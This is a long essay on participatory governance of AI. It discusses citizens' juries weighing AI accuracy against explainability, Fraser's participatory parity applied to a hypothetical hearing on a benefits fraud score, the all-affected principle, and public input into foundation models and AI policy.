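Affected people can also help interpret a study's results. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* describes a randomised trial of ways to tell patients about AI around the time of an operation. Three advisers with lived experience reviewed the patient materials beforehand. They helped remove technical and promotional wording and make it clearer that human professionals remained responsible. After the main analysis, a public advisory group read a plain summary of the findings and influenced how the researchers interpreted them, including what a reduction in anxiety meant to patients.

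The advisers' contribution was useful but limited. They did not change the outcomes the trial measured or the plan for analysing them, and the researchers call the advisers' role consultative. The advisers could have objected to what the trial measured only after the researchers had designed it.

HIV researchers have involved affected people earlier in the research. In *Who is the expert?*, people living with HIV helped draw the causal diagram for a study of ageing. The arrows in such a diagram show what the researchers think affects what, and researchers use the diagram to decide which factors to adjust for. If they leave out something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, their estimate can be wrong however much data they collect. Anyone who evaluates an AI system's effects on people has to make similar choices, though this study is not about AI.

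### The juries that preferred unexplained AI

Many professionals assume that people want explanations of decisions an AI system makes about them. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues put this assumption to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, and they reported the study in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear witnesses, discuss a question and vote on it. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who met for five days and received £500 each.

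The 36 jurors considered four uses of AI and chose among three systems for each. One system was less accurate than human experts but gave full explanations of its decisions, one matched the experts and gave partial explanations, and one was more accurate than the experts but gave none. The table shows how the jurors voted.

| Use of AI | Least accurate, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | Most accurate, no explanation |
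|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In healthcare, most jurors thought accuracy mattered much more than explanation. One group in Coventry compared a kidney match to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could challenge biased decisions and offenders could learn what to change.

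The juries also disagreed with each other. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Both juries had heard the same witnesses and used the same materials. A company that consulted only the Coventry jury would have found a clear public preference that the Manchester jury did not share.

Van der Veer and colleagues contrast the healthcare votes with a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI. The survey didn't ask the physicians to give up any accuracy, so the results don't necessarily conflict. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports survey experiments that support the juries' votes. In one, people used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability for five uses of AI. Researchers in both this study and the jury study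 told participants that more of one often means less of the other. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes just as accurate, in which case patients could have both.

The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, but for recruitment and criminal justice they heard from people who would use the systems. No rejected applicant or former suspect described what it was like to get a decision without reasons. The jurors voted on which automated system to choose and could not reject them all. An Australian jury in 2023, described in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, considered a more open question: under what circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to diagnose disease.

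The juries are good evidence that professionals can misjudge what the public wants, but much weaker evidence about affected people, because the organisers screened out applicants with a special interest in the topic. People waiting for a kidney might have voted the same way, but nobody counted their votes separately.

### Subjectivity, reliability and generality

The scientists Price had met worried about rigour. Matias and Price discuss the worries that participants will be subjective, that their data will be unreliable, that the results won't apply elsewhere, and that the work will be impractical.

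Equipoise is part of Matias and Price's answer on subjectivity. They cite truth commissions and disputes over who should receive donated organs, where opponents committed to an evidence-based process. The vendor and the claimants' group at the benefits hearing could do the same by agreeing, before anyone traces the withdrawn claims, how many honest withdrawals would be too many. Neither side would have to be neutral, but both would have to prefer getting an answer over leaving the dispute open, and the vendor may not.

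On reliability, Matias and Price argue that volunteers can produce robust data when the work means something to them. Researchers can check this by giving two people the same material. Suppose two volunteers each read the same 100 complaints, each marks five as sexual violence, and they have three of those five in common. They agree on 96 complaints out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each marked five at random would agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

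(0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

That is only moderate, so the researchers would need clearer instructions or more readers. They can run the same test on professional coders instead of assuming that either group is more reliable.

It is harder to show that a finding from one community applies elsewhere. Matias and Price start from the fact that AI systems adapt to their social setting. A technical test in one setting may therefore not predict what happens in another either. This is a fair reply to scientists who would rely on technical tests alone, but it doesn't make a finding from rural Togo true in a large city. Participants can help researchers find out where a result stops applying. Matias and Price note that talking to participants after an experiment can reveal that the platform changed partway through, or that something else the researchers hadn't measured affected the results.

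### How strong the evidence is

The case studies refute the claim that participation always makes research worse, since one good counterexample is enough and the missing-persons investigation in Chicago is one. But they can't show how much participation helps on average, because people mostly write case studies about projects that worked.

Participation can look far more effective than it is if researchers mostly write up the projects it improved. Suppose participation improves 30 projects out of 100, makes no difference to 60 and harms 10, and researchers write up 80% of the improved projects but only 10% of the others. Readers then see 24 improved projects, six unchanged and one harmed, so participation seems to help 77% of the time when it helps only 30% of the time. Collecting more case studies in the same way would make readers more confident in the same wrong figure.

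Researchers could avoid this problem by assessing the same system with and without affected participants and comparing the findings. Such controlled comparisons appear to be very rare, and several studies that look like them compare something else. *The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine participatory AI projects, including one in which an algorithm gave fairer results on past data than human-led methods had. That compares an algorithm with people, so it can't show whether the same algorithm would have been less fair if nobody had consulted the community. The trial with surgical patients randomised how staff communicated with patients, but not whether the researchers had advisers. Matias and Price also describe a field experiment on Reddit in which participants' ideas led to a theory of how fact-checking affects what an algorithm recommends. The experiment tested the idea about fact-checking,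 but not whether researchers working alone would have thought of it.

*Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, a paper about people in east London with several long-term illnesses, calls it an "assumption" that involving patients leads to more transparent AI and fairer outcomes. It also notes that healthcare has few examples of participatory AI in practice.

A city could run a fair test of whether flagged claimants help auditors find problems without spending much. It could give ten small teams of auditors the same fraud-scoring system and the same number of days. Five teams, chosen at random, would work with flagged claimants. The other five would get an extra auditor at the same cost, because a larger team might find more problems whoever joined it. Reviewers who didn't know which team had reported what would check every reported problem and count both real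 errors and false alarms.

Such a test could show whether claimants help auditors find errors, but it would miss some of what participants contributed in the studies above. The Dutch participant who asked whether AI would understand patients any better than a doctor had not found an error, so reviewers with a checklist of errors would have given the question no points. The city could ask its reviewers to score new questions too, but it would then need to decide who is qualified to judge them.

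The evidence that participation leads to better decisions is weaker still, because officials can ignore a good finding. The British juries influenced national guidance on explaining AI decisions, which advises organisations to consider the context in which they use a system. But to show that the guidance improved decisions, someone would have to track how hospitals and employers used it and what happened to their patients and job applicants.

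## Participatory parity: what equal standing requires

The evidence that hearing affected people leads to better decisions is still weak. The argument that justice requires hearing them doesn't depend on that evidence, but it is vague, because "people are owed a say" could mean a comment box or a veto. Fraser (1996) offers a more definite standard in *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*. She argues that justice requires social arrangements that let all adults "interact with one another as peers", and she calls this participatory parity.

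Fraser wanted to settle a dispute on the political left between people who thought injustice was basically economic and called for redistribution, and people who thought it was cultural and called for recognition of groups that society looks down on. She argued that nearly all oppressed groups suffer both kinds of injustice, and that neither kind is merely a by-product of the other. A Black Wall Street banker may be unable to get a taxi to stop despite his money, while a skilled white man may lose his factory job because of a speculative merger, not because anyone despises him. Fraser uses parity as a common measure for both cases, since each man faces an obstacle to taking part in social life on the same terms as other people.

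### The conditions of parity

Equal legal rights are necessary for parity, but Fraser thinks they are not enough. One of her examples is a mostly Christian country that holds an election on a Jewish holiday. Every citizen has a vote, but observant Jews face an obstacle that other voters don't.

Her objective condition is that people have enough resources to be independent and to have a "voice". This rules out deprivation, exploitation and gross disparities in wealth, income and leisure time. She accepts that some economic inequality is inevitable and unobjectionable, and leaves open how much is too much.

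Fraser's intersubjective condition concerns status. Laws, professions and official routines contain assumptions about what different kinds of people are worth. Fraser requires these institutionalised patterns of value to express equal respect for everyone and give everyone an equal chance of earning esteem. She calls a breach of this condition misrecognition. Officials can misrecognise people by exaggerating their differences or by ignoring a difference that matters, as in the case of the election timetable.

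Misrecognition in this sense is a fact about institutions and doesn't depend on what anyone feels. Fraser defines it this way for several reasons. If the injury were damage to the victims' self-image, it would be easy to blame them for it. If it were prejudice in other people's minds, remedying it would mean policing their beliefs. A claim that rested on a psychological theory would also fail if the theory were false. Outsiders can check an institutional obstacle much more easily than a state of mind. The councillors at the benefits hearing may feel only sympathy for the claimant, but their agenda still lists her under "public comment".

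Fraser's definition leaves out some harmful prejudice. A councillor who privately assumes that claimants lie can do harm even if no rule or routine supports his assumption, but the definition covers him only if that assumption is part of a wider pattern.

Her discussion of welfare comes close to the case of the fraud score. Benefits for the poor redistribute money most directly, but they also single out their recipients, whom the public may come to see as scroungers. In her view, the main American programme for poor families gave them very little money and severely damaged their standing. She concludes that people should judge every welfare reform by its effects on both money and standing. A fraud score needs the same two checks. It may save public money, but a city that scores benefit claims and never scores landlords' claims for tax relief also shows the public that it suspects benefit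 claimants and not landlords.

In a footnote to the lectures, Fraser allowed for a third kind of obstacle, which she called political. Decision rules can shut people out even when they have enough money and nobody looks down on them. Her example was winner-takes-all elections. Suppose benefit claimants make up 30% of the voters in each of ten wards and all vote for one party, while everyone else votes for another. The claimants' party wins none of the ten seats, although a proportional system would give it three.

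Fraser developed this condition in 2005, when she added representation to distribution and recognition as a dimension of justice (Ferrarese, 2015, *Nancy Fraser and the Theory of Participatory Parity*). *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice*, a critique of her theory, explains that representation covers both a political community's decision rules and its boundaries. The all-affected principle applies to the boundaries, which determine who counts as a member at all.

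### Why ignoring status does not remove it

Declaring everyone in a meeting equal and giving each person five minutes to speak does not ensure a fair hearing. Fraser (1990) explained why in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, a response to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He had described an ideal of public debate that arose in early modern Europe, in which private citizens would meet to discuss matters of common concern, set aside differences of birth and fortune, and talk as if they were equals. Fraser objected to the assumption that people can set these differences aside by acting as if they were equal.

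Historians had found that the differences still affected the debates. Joan Landes argued that French republicans developed a style of public speech they considered rational, virtuous and manly, in deliberate contrast to the salons, which had been friendlier to women. Geoff Eley described the clubs and societies of the period as a training ground for middle-class men preparing to govern. People admitted later would still have had to talk like those men to be taken seriously.

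For a modern example, Fraser cites research on meetings of men and women. Men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, they speak more often and for longer, and people more often ignore what women say. She gives no figures, so her essay doesn't show how large these effects are. But even a small effect would support her main point that pretending not to notice an inequality usually helps the people who benefit from it.

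The chair's five-minute rule has this problem. The engineer has slides and has probably given the same talk to other councils. The claimant has never spoken in a council chamber, and she is addressing the people who run the office that will decide her next claim. Fraser thinks it is usually better to discuss such inequalities openly. The chair could ask the engineer to explain her terms, for instance, and promise the claimant that nothing she says will affect her benefits.

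Fraser argues that people can debate as peers only in a society without systematic domination. Such a society requires rough equality, though not identical incomes, so she doesn't believe good chairing can solve the whole problem. Full parity is out of reach in any unequal society, and the practical task is to get closer to it.

### Separate forums

If a single public debate favours the people who already dominate it, other groups also need places to talk among themselves. Fraser calls these places "subaltern counterpublics". There, people can work out what they need and how to describe it, without supervision by more powerful groups. Her main example is the American feminist movement, which had its own journals, bookshops, conferences and meeting places. Feminists there invented terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape", then used them in debates with the wider public.

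The organiser's meetings with flagged claimants could serve the same purpose. People who compare their letters without officials present may discover that several of them gave up because they were frightened or had run out of money. They may also find their own name for what the city calls a prevented fraud, and could begin to work out a standpoint.

Fraser sees a separate forum as a place where a group can withdraw, regroup and train for arguments with the wider public, not as a place to stay apart. She warns that some of these forums are openly anti-democratic and others exclude people informally. Their members can also be wrong about the facts, as the campaigners against the MMR vaccine were.

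According to *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser’s “Rethinking the Public Sphere”*, Fraser's attention to inequality within debates and her case for many competing publics are now established ideas in deliberative democratic theory. Their acceptance doesn't show that separate forums change decisions. Officials can listen to a well-prepared group and still set aside its main advice, as Amsterdam's officials did with the Participation Council.

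A city that took Fraser's argument seriously could pay for claimants to have a room, childcare and an independent adviser some weeks before the hearing, and keep its own staff away. It would have to promise the money regardless of what the claimants decided to say.

### What parity does not require

Parity depends less on equal speaking time than on whether the claimant can question the engineer and get an answer. The engineer may need twenty minutes to explain how the score works, while the claimant needs only five to explain why she had three addresses.

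Seats in proportion to population may not be enough either. If claimants are a tenth of the city's population and get one seat on a panel of ten, the other nine members can outvote their representative every time. For decisions about claimants' own income, parity might require more seats or a veto on certain questions.

People can also have parity without reaching agreement. Fraser expects groups with unequal power to contest one another's views as often as they deliberate together. The council could buy the system against the claimants' wishes without denying them parity, as long as they had a real chance to defeat the proposal.

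Equal standing also does not require giving every claim equal weight. Fraser thinks, for example, that it is not unjust to give creationist beliefs little regard when allocating research funds or writing a science curriculum, because treating them as equal there would undermine the practice of science. But she thinks it would be unjust to hold the same beliefs against people who need health care. She also argues that people have an equal right to pursue esteem under fair conditions, but not an equal right to esteem itself, which would make esteem meaningless.

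This example does not settle who decides what would undermine a practice. Creationism is an easy case, but the engineer could use Fraser's argument to claim that claimants' stories do not belong in a technical review.

The philosopher of science Helen Longino offers a better test for such cases in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argues that scientific communities produce knowledge through criticism. For this to work, a community must have recognised places for criticism, change its views in response, share public standards for judging arguments, and maintain what she calls "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. This means that political or economic power must not determine whose criticism counts, though people's authority on a particular question can still depend on their training and past record.

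At the benefits hearing, tempered equality would let the claimant challenge any figure and require the engineer or the statistician to respond. It would not make her a statistician, and if she thinks more than four in five flagged people are honest, she has to give a reason that others can examine. The organiser has given such a reason by pointing to the withdrawn claims, and the engineer can't dismiss it on the ground that the organiser has no degree. The shared standards might favour the people who wrote them, so Longino leaves the standards open to criticism too.

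Longino's condition of tempered equality is about what to believe. No training can settle whether the frauds caught are worth the delays, so claimants should have the same untempered standing as everyone else on that question.

### Parity at the benefits hearing

The benefits hearing breaches each of Fraser's conditions in a different way. The remedies in the table are examples, and she doesn't prescribe them.

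| Obstacle | Condition breached | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A flag stops people's money for weeks, and some honest claimants give up before they can contest it | Objective: they lack the resources for independence and voice | Keep paying until an investigator finds evidence of fraud, and cover the cost of attending the hearing |
| The system counts frequent moves as a sign of fraud, and the agenda lists claimants under "public comment" | Intersubjective: official routines treat claimants as less worthy of respect | Ask people why they moved before holding it against them, and list all four speakers as witnesses |
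| The council can hear claimants, ignore them and give no reasons | Political: the decision rules give claimants no effective voice | Give claimants' representatives a vote on the purchase, or at least a right to question the vendor and receive a written reply |

None of these remedies can replace the others, because calling the claimant a witness, paying her rent and giving her a vote solve different problems. One remedy can also work against another. If the benefits office counted a fee for attending the hearing as income, it might cut her next payment. Fraser describes a similar problem with special leave for pregnancy, which recognises a need that only some workers have but may discourage employers from hiring women of childbearing age.

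Continuing the payments would also cost money. Suppose each claim is worth £100 a week and every investigation takes seven weeks. If the city paid everyone in the meantime, the 240 fraudulent claimants would receive £168,000, some of which the city would never recover. The 970 honest claimants would receive a total of £679,000 without having to wait for it. Parity is a strong reason to accept the loss, but Fraser doesn't say how large a loss would be too much.

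### Whether anyone can tell what parity requires

In *Parity of Participation and the Politics of Status*, Armstrong and Thompson argue that modern societies are too complicated for anyone to say exactly what parity requires. A Catholic woman may compete equally with men in education but not at work, and may be disadvantaged as a Catholic in housing but not in welfare. Improving one group's status can also worsen another's. Recognising gay marriage makes gay couples equal to heterosexual couples, but it may entrench married people's advantages over unmarried people. Fraser says that either recognising gay marriage or ending the privileges of marriage would be compatible with parity. Armstrong and Thompson call this "rather too easy", because it is not clear that either would remove every inequality of status.

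They also doubt that everyone who believes in equal moral worth has to accept parity. The philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin started from the same belief and developed quite different theories of justice.

A fraud score can raise the same difficulty. Suppose the city has enough investigators for 1,210 cases and always uses them all. If the city drops the address field, the system will still flag 1,210 people, but more of them may have wages that vary from month to month. The change would then help claimants who have lost their homes but harm claimants with irregular work.

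Armstrong and Thompson don't reject parity, and they accept that this complexity would cause problems for any attempt to reform social status. Their objection is stronger against a detailed plan for an equal society than against Fraser's practical advice to look for particular obstacles and fit the remedy to each. The council doesn't need a complete account of parity to see that someone without the bus fare can't attend. But after removing an obstacle, it should check whether it has created one for somebody else.

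### Whether the standard presupposes itself

Fraser wants citizens to decide through fair debate what parity requires in a particular case, but a debate is fair only if the participants already have parity. She admitted in the lectures that this is circular but denied that the circle is vicious, because people can take part in a practice and also criticise the terms on which they take part.

*On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* argues that the circle is often vicious, because people who lack money, status and political voice are likely to lose the debate about who should have them. Criticising the terms of that debate helps only if the people already included are willing to share power, know whom they have left out and have the means to include them. Separate forums can expose an injustice, but they can't force anyone to correct it.

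Fraser has also suggested that debate need only be "good enough", meaning that it reduces disparities so that the next round is somewhat fairer. The article objects that she doesn't say in any detail what this takes. It proposes a minimum standard, which might include a minimum wage, an elected government with votes for all, and freedom from the kind of contempt that seriously damages people's prospects. A constitution could protect this minimum so that only a large majority could change it. Citizens would then debate anything more ambitious, including whether to aim for full parity.

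The council could do something similar on a small scale. Before the hearing, it could guarantee that payments will continue during investigations, that claimants will receive the vendor's documents two weeks in advance, and that they may question the vendor. Somebody would have to choose these guarantees without a perfectly fair debate, but claimants could then use them to argue for better ones.

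### When a group's demands subordinate its own members

A group that suffers injustice can also treat some of its own members unjustly. In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser names "reification" as one of the problems facing movements for recognition. Ferrarese explains this as a tendency to simplify and freeze a group's identity, which can encourage intolerance and help preserve men's power over women within the group.

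Fraser responds by applying her standard within groups as well as between them. People who demand recognition must show that current arrangements deny them parity and that meeting their demand would not deny it to anyone else, inside or outside the group. Suppose the claimants' group asks the city to exempt parents from the fraud score and concentrate on single men, who seldom come to its meetings. The demand would come from affected people, but it would fail Fraser's test because it would deny parity to single men.

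The test is harder to apply when members of a group disagree about whether a practice is demeaning. Fraser discusses the French dispute over Muslim girls who wear headscarves at school. Armstrong and Thompson read her as implying that schools should allow the headscarf because Muslims disagree about what it means, but they doubt that this is a good reason for a policy that endorses the headscarf. In any such dispute, officials who overrule a group to protect its weaker members should hear from those members first.

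### Stereotypes in generative AI

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, apply Fraser's standard to systems that produce text, pictures and other media. These systems depict social groups when they tailor answers to the groups a user seems to belong to, describe cultures, or play characters from particular backgrounds. Developers who worry about stereotypes often try to make the depictions more accurate by collecting opinions from members of a group, training the model to match them, and measuring how closely it does.

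Engelmann and Susser accept that inaccuracy can be a sign of injustice, but they think the underlying wrong is misrecognition. A depiction is unjust when it helps keep people in a lower position, and an accurate one can do that too. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce but arguably reinforced the associations that keep women's status lower.

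Suppose 60% of a country's doctors are men. A model that always draws the most typical doctor will draw a man every time. A developer who cares only about accuracy will reduce the share of men to 60% and stop. Whether to go further and show equal numbers of men and women depends on how the pictures affect women's standing, which employment figures don't measure.

Accuracy also raises the question of who has the authority to decide what counts as an accurate picture of a group. Developers can consult its members, but the developers usually choose whom to consult and what to do with the answers. Groups have no clear boundaries, and their members disagree. When annotators prefer different answers, the usual training methods combine their judgements into a single score that no longer shows the disagreement.

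Engelmann and Susser conclude that the public must settle these questions by argument, and they quote Fraser's remark that no "algorithmic metric or method" can calculate parity. They make a good case that accuracy is not enough, but they give developers little help in deciding what to do instead. No public assembly could discuss every picture a model produces. They concede that deliberately unrealistic pictures might make a system less reliable and less trusted. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure how much generated pictures affect the way people treat one another, which is what would make the pictures unjust on Fraser's account.

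### Data justice and collective action

Data justice researchers study how the collection and use of data affect social inequality. Dencik (2025), in *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, applies Fraser's three questions about justice to the field: what it concerns, whom it covers and how people should decide. Looking mainly at Europe, Dencik finds that governments, companies and campaigners have concentrated on individual rights, such as privacy, and on technical or market remedies. Technologists who try to remove bias from algorithms often decide both what the injustice is and how to correct it, with little attention to the communities that suffer most from it.

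The benefits hearing shows how individual rights can fall short. If the claimant had a right to see her own file, she could learn from it that her addresses had triggered the flag, but not that honest people across the city were withdrawing their claims.

Dencik argues for collective responses, and uses Fraser's economic, cultural and political dimensions of justice to support a radical change in who takes part in decisions. Dencik cites research that workplaces where employees share in decisions, as is common in Germany and Sweden, are much better equipped to deal with unjust data systems. Many trade unions are also trying to organise workers more widely instead of concentrating on data rights.

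One of Dencik's own examples shows that rights can protect a whole group. Campaign organisations in the Netherlands went to court over SyRI, a data system the authorities used in welfare, and won on the ground that it infringed human rights. The ruling benefited welfare claimants who had never heard of SyRI. But such a victory only removes a system, and claimants may still have no say in what replaces it.

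## Who belongs to the affected community and who may speak for it

A city that wants to give affected people a say in a data system must first decide who counts as affected. Fraser's standard can't settle this alone, because it requires people to take part as peers but doesn't specify which people.

### The all-affected principle

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code in *The All-Affected Principle*. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately listed its odd results. The same resident might get a vote on schools but not on zoning. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America told Dahl,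 half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

The main objection is that nearly every decision affects nearly everyone. A fraud score affects the claimant who waits seven weeks for money, the sister who puts her up, the landlord who is owed rent, the taxpayers who fund the benefits, and claimants in any city that later copies the system. The council can't list everyone affected before it votes, because who is affected depends partly on what it decides.

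The philosopher Robert Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might possibly affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his reading of the principle is the only coherent one, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of limiting who decides.

The principle is easier to apply if influence can mean less than a vote. Fung and Gray also count as influence a right to speak, bargaining by a trade union, and a duty on officials to review how a decision affects people. The council could owe the landlord a paragraph in its impact assessment and the claimant much more, but it would still need a way to tell their cases apart.

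### Fraser's change of mind

Fraser (2005), in *Re-Framing Justice in a Globalizing World*, called the all-affected principle the "most promising candidate" for deciding who counts when an injustice crosses national borders. She gave it up in *Abnormal Justice*, partly because of the "butterfly effect", by which everything affects everyone, and partly because the principle leaves the choice of who counts to social scientists, as if they had uncontroversial facts about who affects whom.

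Her second reason applies to the fraud score. The engineer and the organiser disagree about whether honest people are withdrawing their claims. If the city used its own records to list the people the system had harmed, it would leave out everyone whose claim it had wrongly recorded as a prevented fraud.

Fraser replaced the all-affected principle with the all-subjected principle, under which everyone subject to a structure of governance deserves equal consideration in relation to it. She uses "structure of governance" to mean any body that makes enforceable rules for a large part of people's dealings with one another, including non-state bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Her two positions are closer than their names suggest, since in 2005 she had already explained being affected as living under a common framework that sets the ground rules.

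Others count people as affected only when the effects on them are serious. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* counts only effects on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. Mushkani proposes a right to share power over AI systems that "materially shape" people's lives, including the power to shut them down. The narrowest version of this approach would give a say only to those who bear the gravest harm.

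### Three systems, three tests

| System | Who is affected | Who is subject to the rules | Who bears the gravest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | Claimants, relatives who house them, landlords, taxpayers | Everyone who claims, flagged or not | Honest people who lose a home or give up a valid claim |
| Data centre | Neighbours, electricity customers, builders, users of its services | Residents under the planning authority, and customers under the rules of the grid | Probably the nearest households |
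| General-purpose chatbot | Almost everyone | Users, who accept the company's terms | Nobody knows until the harm happens |

For the fraud score, being subject to the rules works best as the test of who belongs to the affected community. It gives the city a definite list that includes people the system hasn't flagged yet. The list also includes dishonest claimants, because the council can't remove them without first deciding who is honest. The test leaves out the sister, who may have lost more than a claimant whose money came on time.

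A planning authority's boundaries may not include everyone affected by a data centre, because electricity and water cross them. A village downstream might lose water because of a decision by an authority that doesn't govern it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) uses the approval of a data centre as an example in a framework for AI governance. One participant in the research called AI "an energy and a land use discussion". A data centre also brings jobs and tax revenue, so people dispute who benefits and who is harmed.

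Weighting votes in proportion to what people stand to lose seems a natural compromise, and Angell and Huseby examine several ways to do this in *The All Affected Principle*. Suppose a data centre will cost 200,000 electricity customers £10 each and 100 neighbouring households £5,000 each. With one vote per household, the neighbours have about 0.05% of the votes. If votes are proportional to losses, the neighbours have 20%, because their losses come to £500,000 out of £2.5 million, but the customers can still outvote them. If only those with the greatest losses had a vote, the neighbours could block a centre that everyone else wanted.

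Someone would also have to put a value on noise and lost sleep before anyone could vote, which again raises Fraser's worry about leaving the choice to technicians. People with the most to lose often have the least power to insist on a fair share. Fung and Gray report the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that having a lot at stake in a bargain often means having no good alternative to it. For example, a claimant who needs the money for rent can't take her claim to another city.

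Some critics think that being affected is the wrong basis altogether for having a say. The philosopher Laura Valentini, a non-citizen who could not vote in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, concluded that she was owed some influence because she helped to sustain the country's shared arrangements, and that being affected was not enough. Her reasoning would support giving a say on benefits to a claimant who has worked for twenty years, but it is worrying because it could exclude claimants who have always been too ill to work.

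No single test suits all three systems. The council could reasonably give everyone subject to the fraud score a right to take part, give those at risk of the most serious harm extra protection, and invite evidence from anyone else the score affects.

### When one model reaches countless groups

Even a project with a single purpose may harm people outside the group it was meant to help. In a case Fung and Gray describe, the Gates Foundation gave some $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. AIDS deaths fell significantly, but infant mortality increased and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some observers blame the foundation's higher pay for drawing doctors and other health workers away from primary care. Consulting only AIDS patients would probably not have revealed this risk.

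Foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers train once and others adapt for many tasks, make it much harder to foresee who will be harmed. The same model might sort job applications in one office and summarise medical notes in another, and its developer may know about neither. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews how outsiders contribute to such models. Most often, paid raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to favour the kind they prefer. Other participants vote on rules for the model's behaviour or try to make it fail.

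In one project, Anthropic asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for its model, and kept only those with high agreement. Suppose 3 people in 1,000 have had their benefits stopped because of a fraud score. A random sample of 1,000 would contain three of them on average, and about one such sample in twenty would contain none (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). A principle that mattered only to them would have little chance of wide support.

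Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every use. They blame this partly on companies, which have little incentive to share control. But they think the ceiling would remain even if a university or a government owned the model, because people's knowledge is about particular settings. A teacher can say a great deal about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should give more weight to "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions".

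"Participation in the Age of Foundation Models" proposes moving most participation from the foundation model to two levels above it. At the "surface", people affected by one particular use, such as a hospital's note-taking tool, would help decide whether to have it at all. At the "subfloor", between the surface and the foundation model, organisations across a whole field, such as healthcare or finance, would share data, audits and rules. For example, patients' groups could pool recordings of different dialects so that each clinic didn't have to collect its own.

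One of the three cases that Suresh and colleagues invent concerns fraud scores for card payments. Volunteers from high-risk groups would test the payment system, a hotline would collect complaints, and working groups of advocates and people with direct experience would look for patterns. The working groups could meet under the payment card industry's existing standards council, whose member firms would pass their guidance on to product teams. This process would probably expose errors that no single cardholder could detect. But the firms could ignore the guidance, so communities would lack the real decision-making power that Suresh and colleagues want them to have.

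Suresh and colleagues also acknowledge that responsibility may become harder to assign when three layers contribute to a harm, and that a subfloor with a very broad remit could centralise power again. They don't say how to draw the boundary of a field, so their proposal narrows the question of who belongs but doesn't settle it.

Later researchers have taken up parts of this plan. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, draws on the subfloor idea and quotes a call for AI "owned and led by journalists". *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026) examines how journalists and editors at one European newsroom viewed taking part in AI adoption. It proposes judging participation by how deep in the organisation it goes and how many people share in it. Both papers focus on people who make the news, although errors may do more harm to the people in the stories. *Scaling Participation in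 Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes building a system from many models contributed by different people. This makes participation easier for people who already train and release models, but few benefit claimants do so.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried sending AI agents to speak for people. The 746 participants helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities by joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent that had interviewed them, or giving their views to a single AI system that then wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

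They also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, and measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched what that person wanted. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities and the group gives each 25 percent, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. The measure subtracts half of this from 100, giving 80. Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Influence also depended on which company's model an agent ran on. Two claimants with identical views could therefore have unequal influence because one gave her agent better instructions.

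The human participants in the experiment held discussions with agents playing invented people, so it didn't show what happens when real opponents all send agents. Agents that are inexpensive to run could let far more people contribute, but somebody still has to decide whose agents to admit.

### Elite capture and deference

Young contrasts publics that a developer can calculate, such as a representative sample, with publics that identify themselves. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) recommends the second kind to policymakers. Affected people would answer an open invitation, and interpreters would help them and the technical experts understand one another. An open invitation can reach people nobody thought to list, which is especially useful when a system has unforeseen uses.

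The people who volunteer may still differ from those who don't. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 flagged claimants have a settled home, internet access and free time. If 10% of them volunteer and 1% of the other 800 do, the council gets 20 volunteers from the first group and 8 from the second, so the best-placed fifth of claimants supplies 71% of the volunteers.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that this is normal. He uses the term "elite capture" for the way a group's better-placed members gain control of what should benefit the whole group. His paper *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* begins with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". She offered it to him, along with her notes. He flinched, though he thought the offer was well meant. Helen knew his race, but she couldn't infer from that alone how much he knew about the people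 in the story. Similarly, in Fazelpour and Fleisher's account, a demographic label doesn't guarantee a standpoint.

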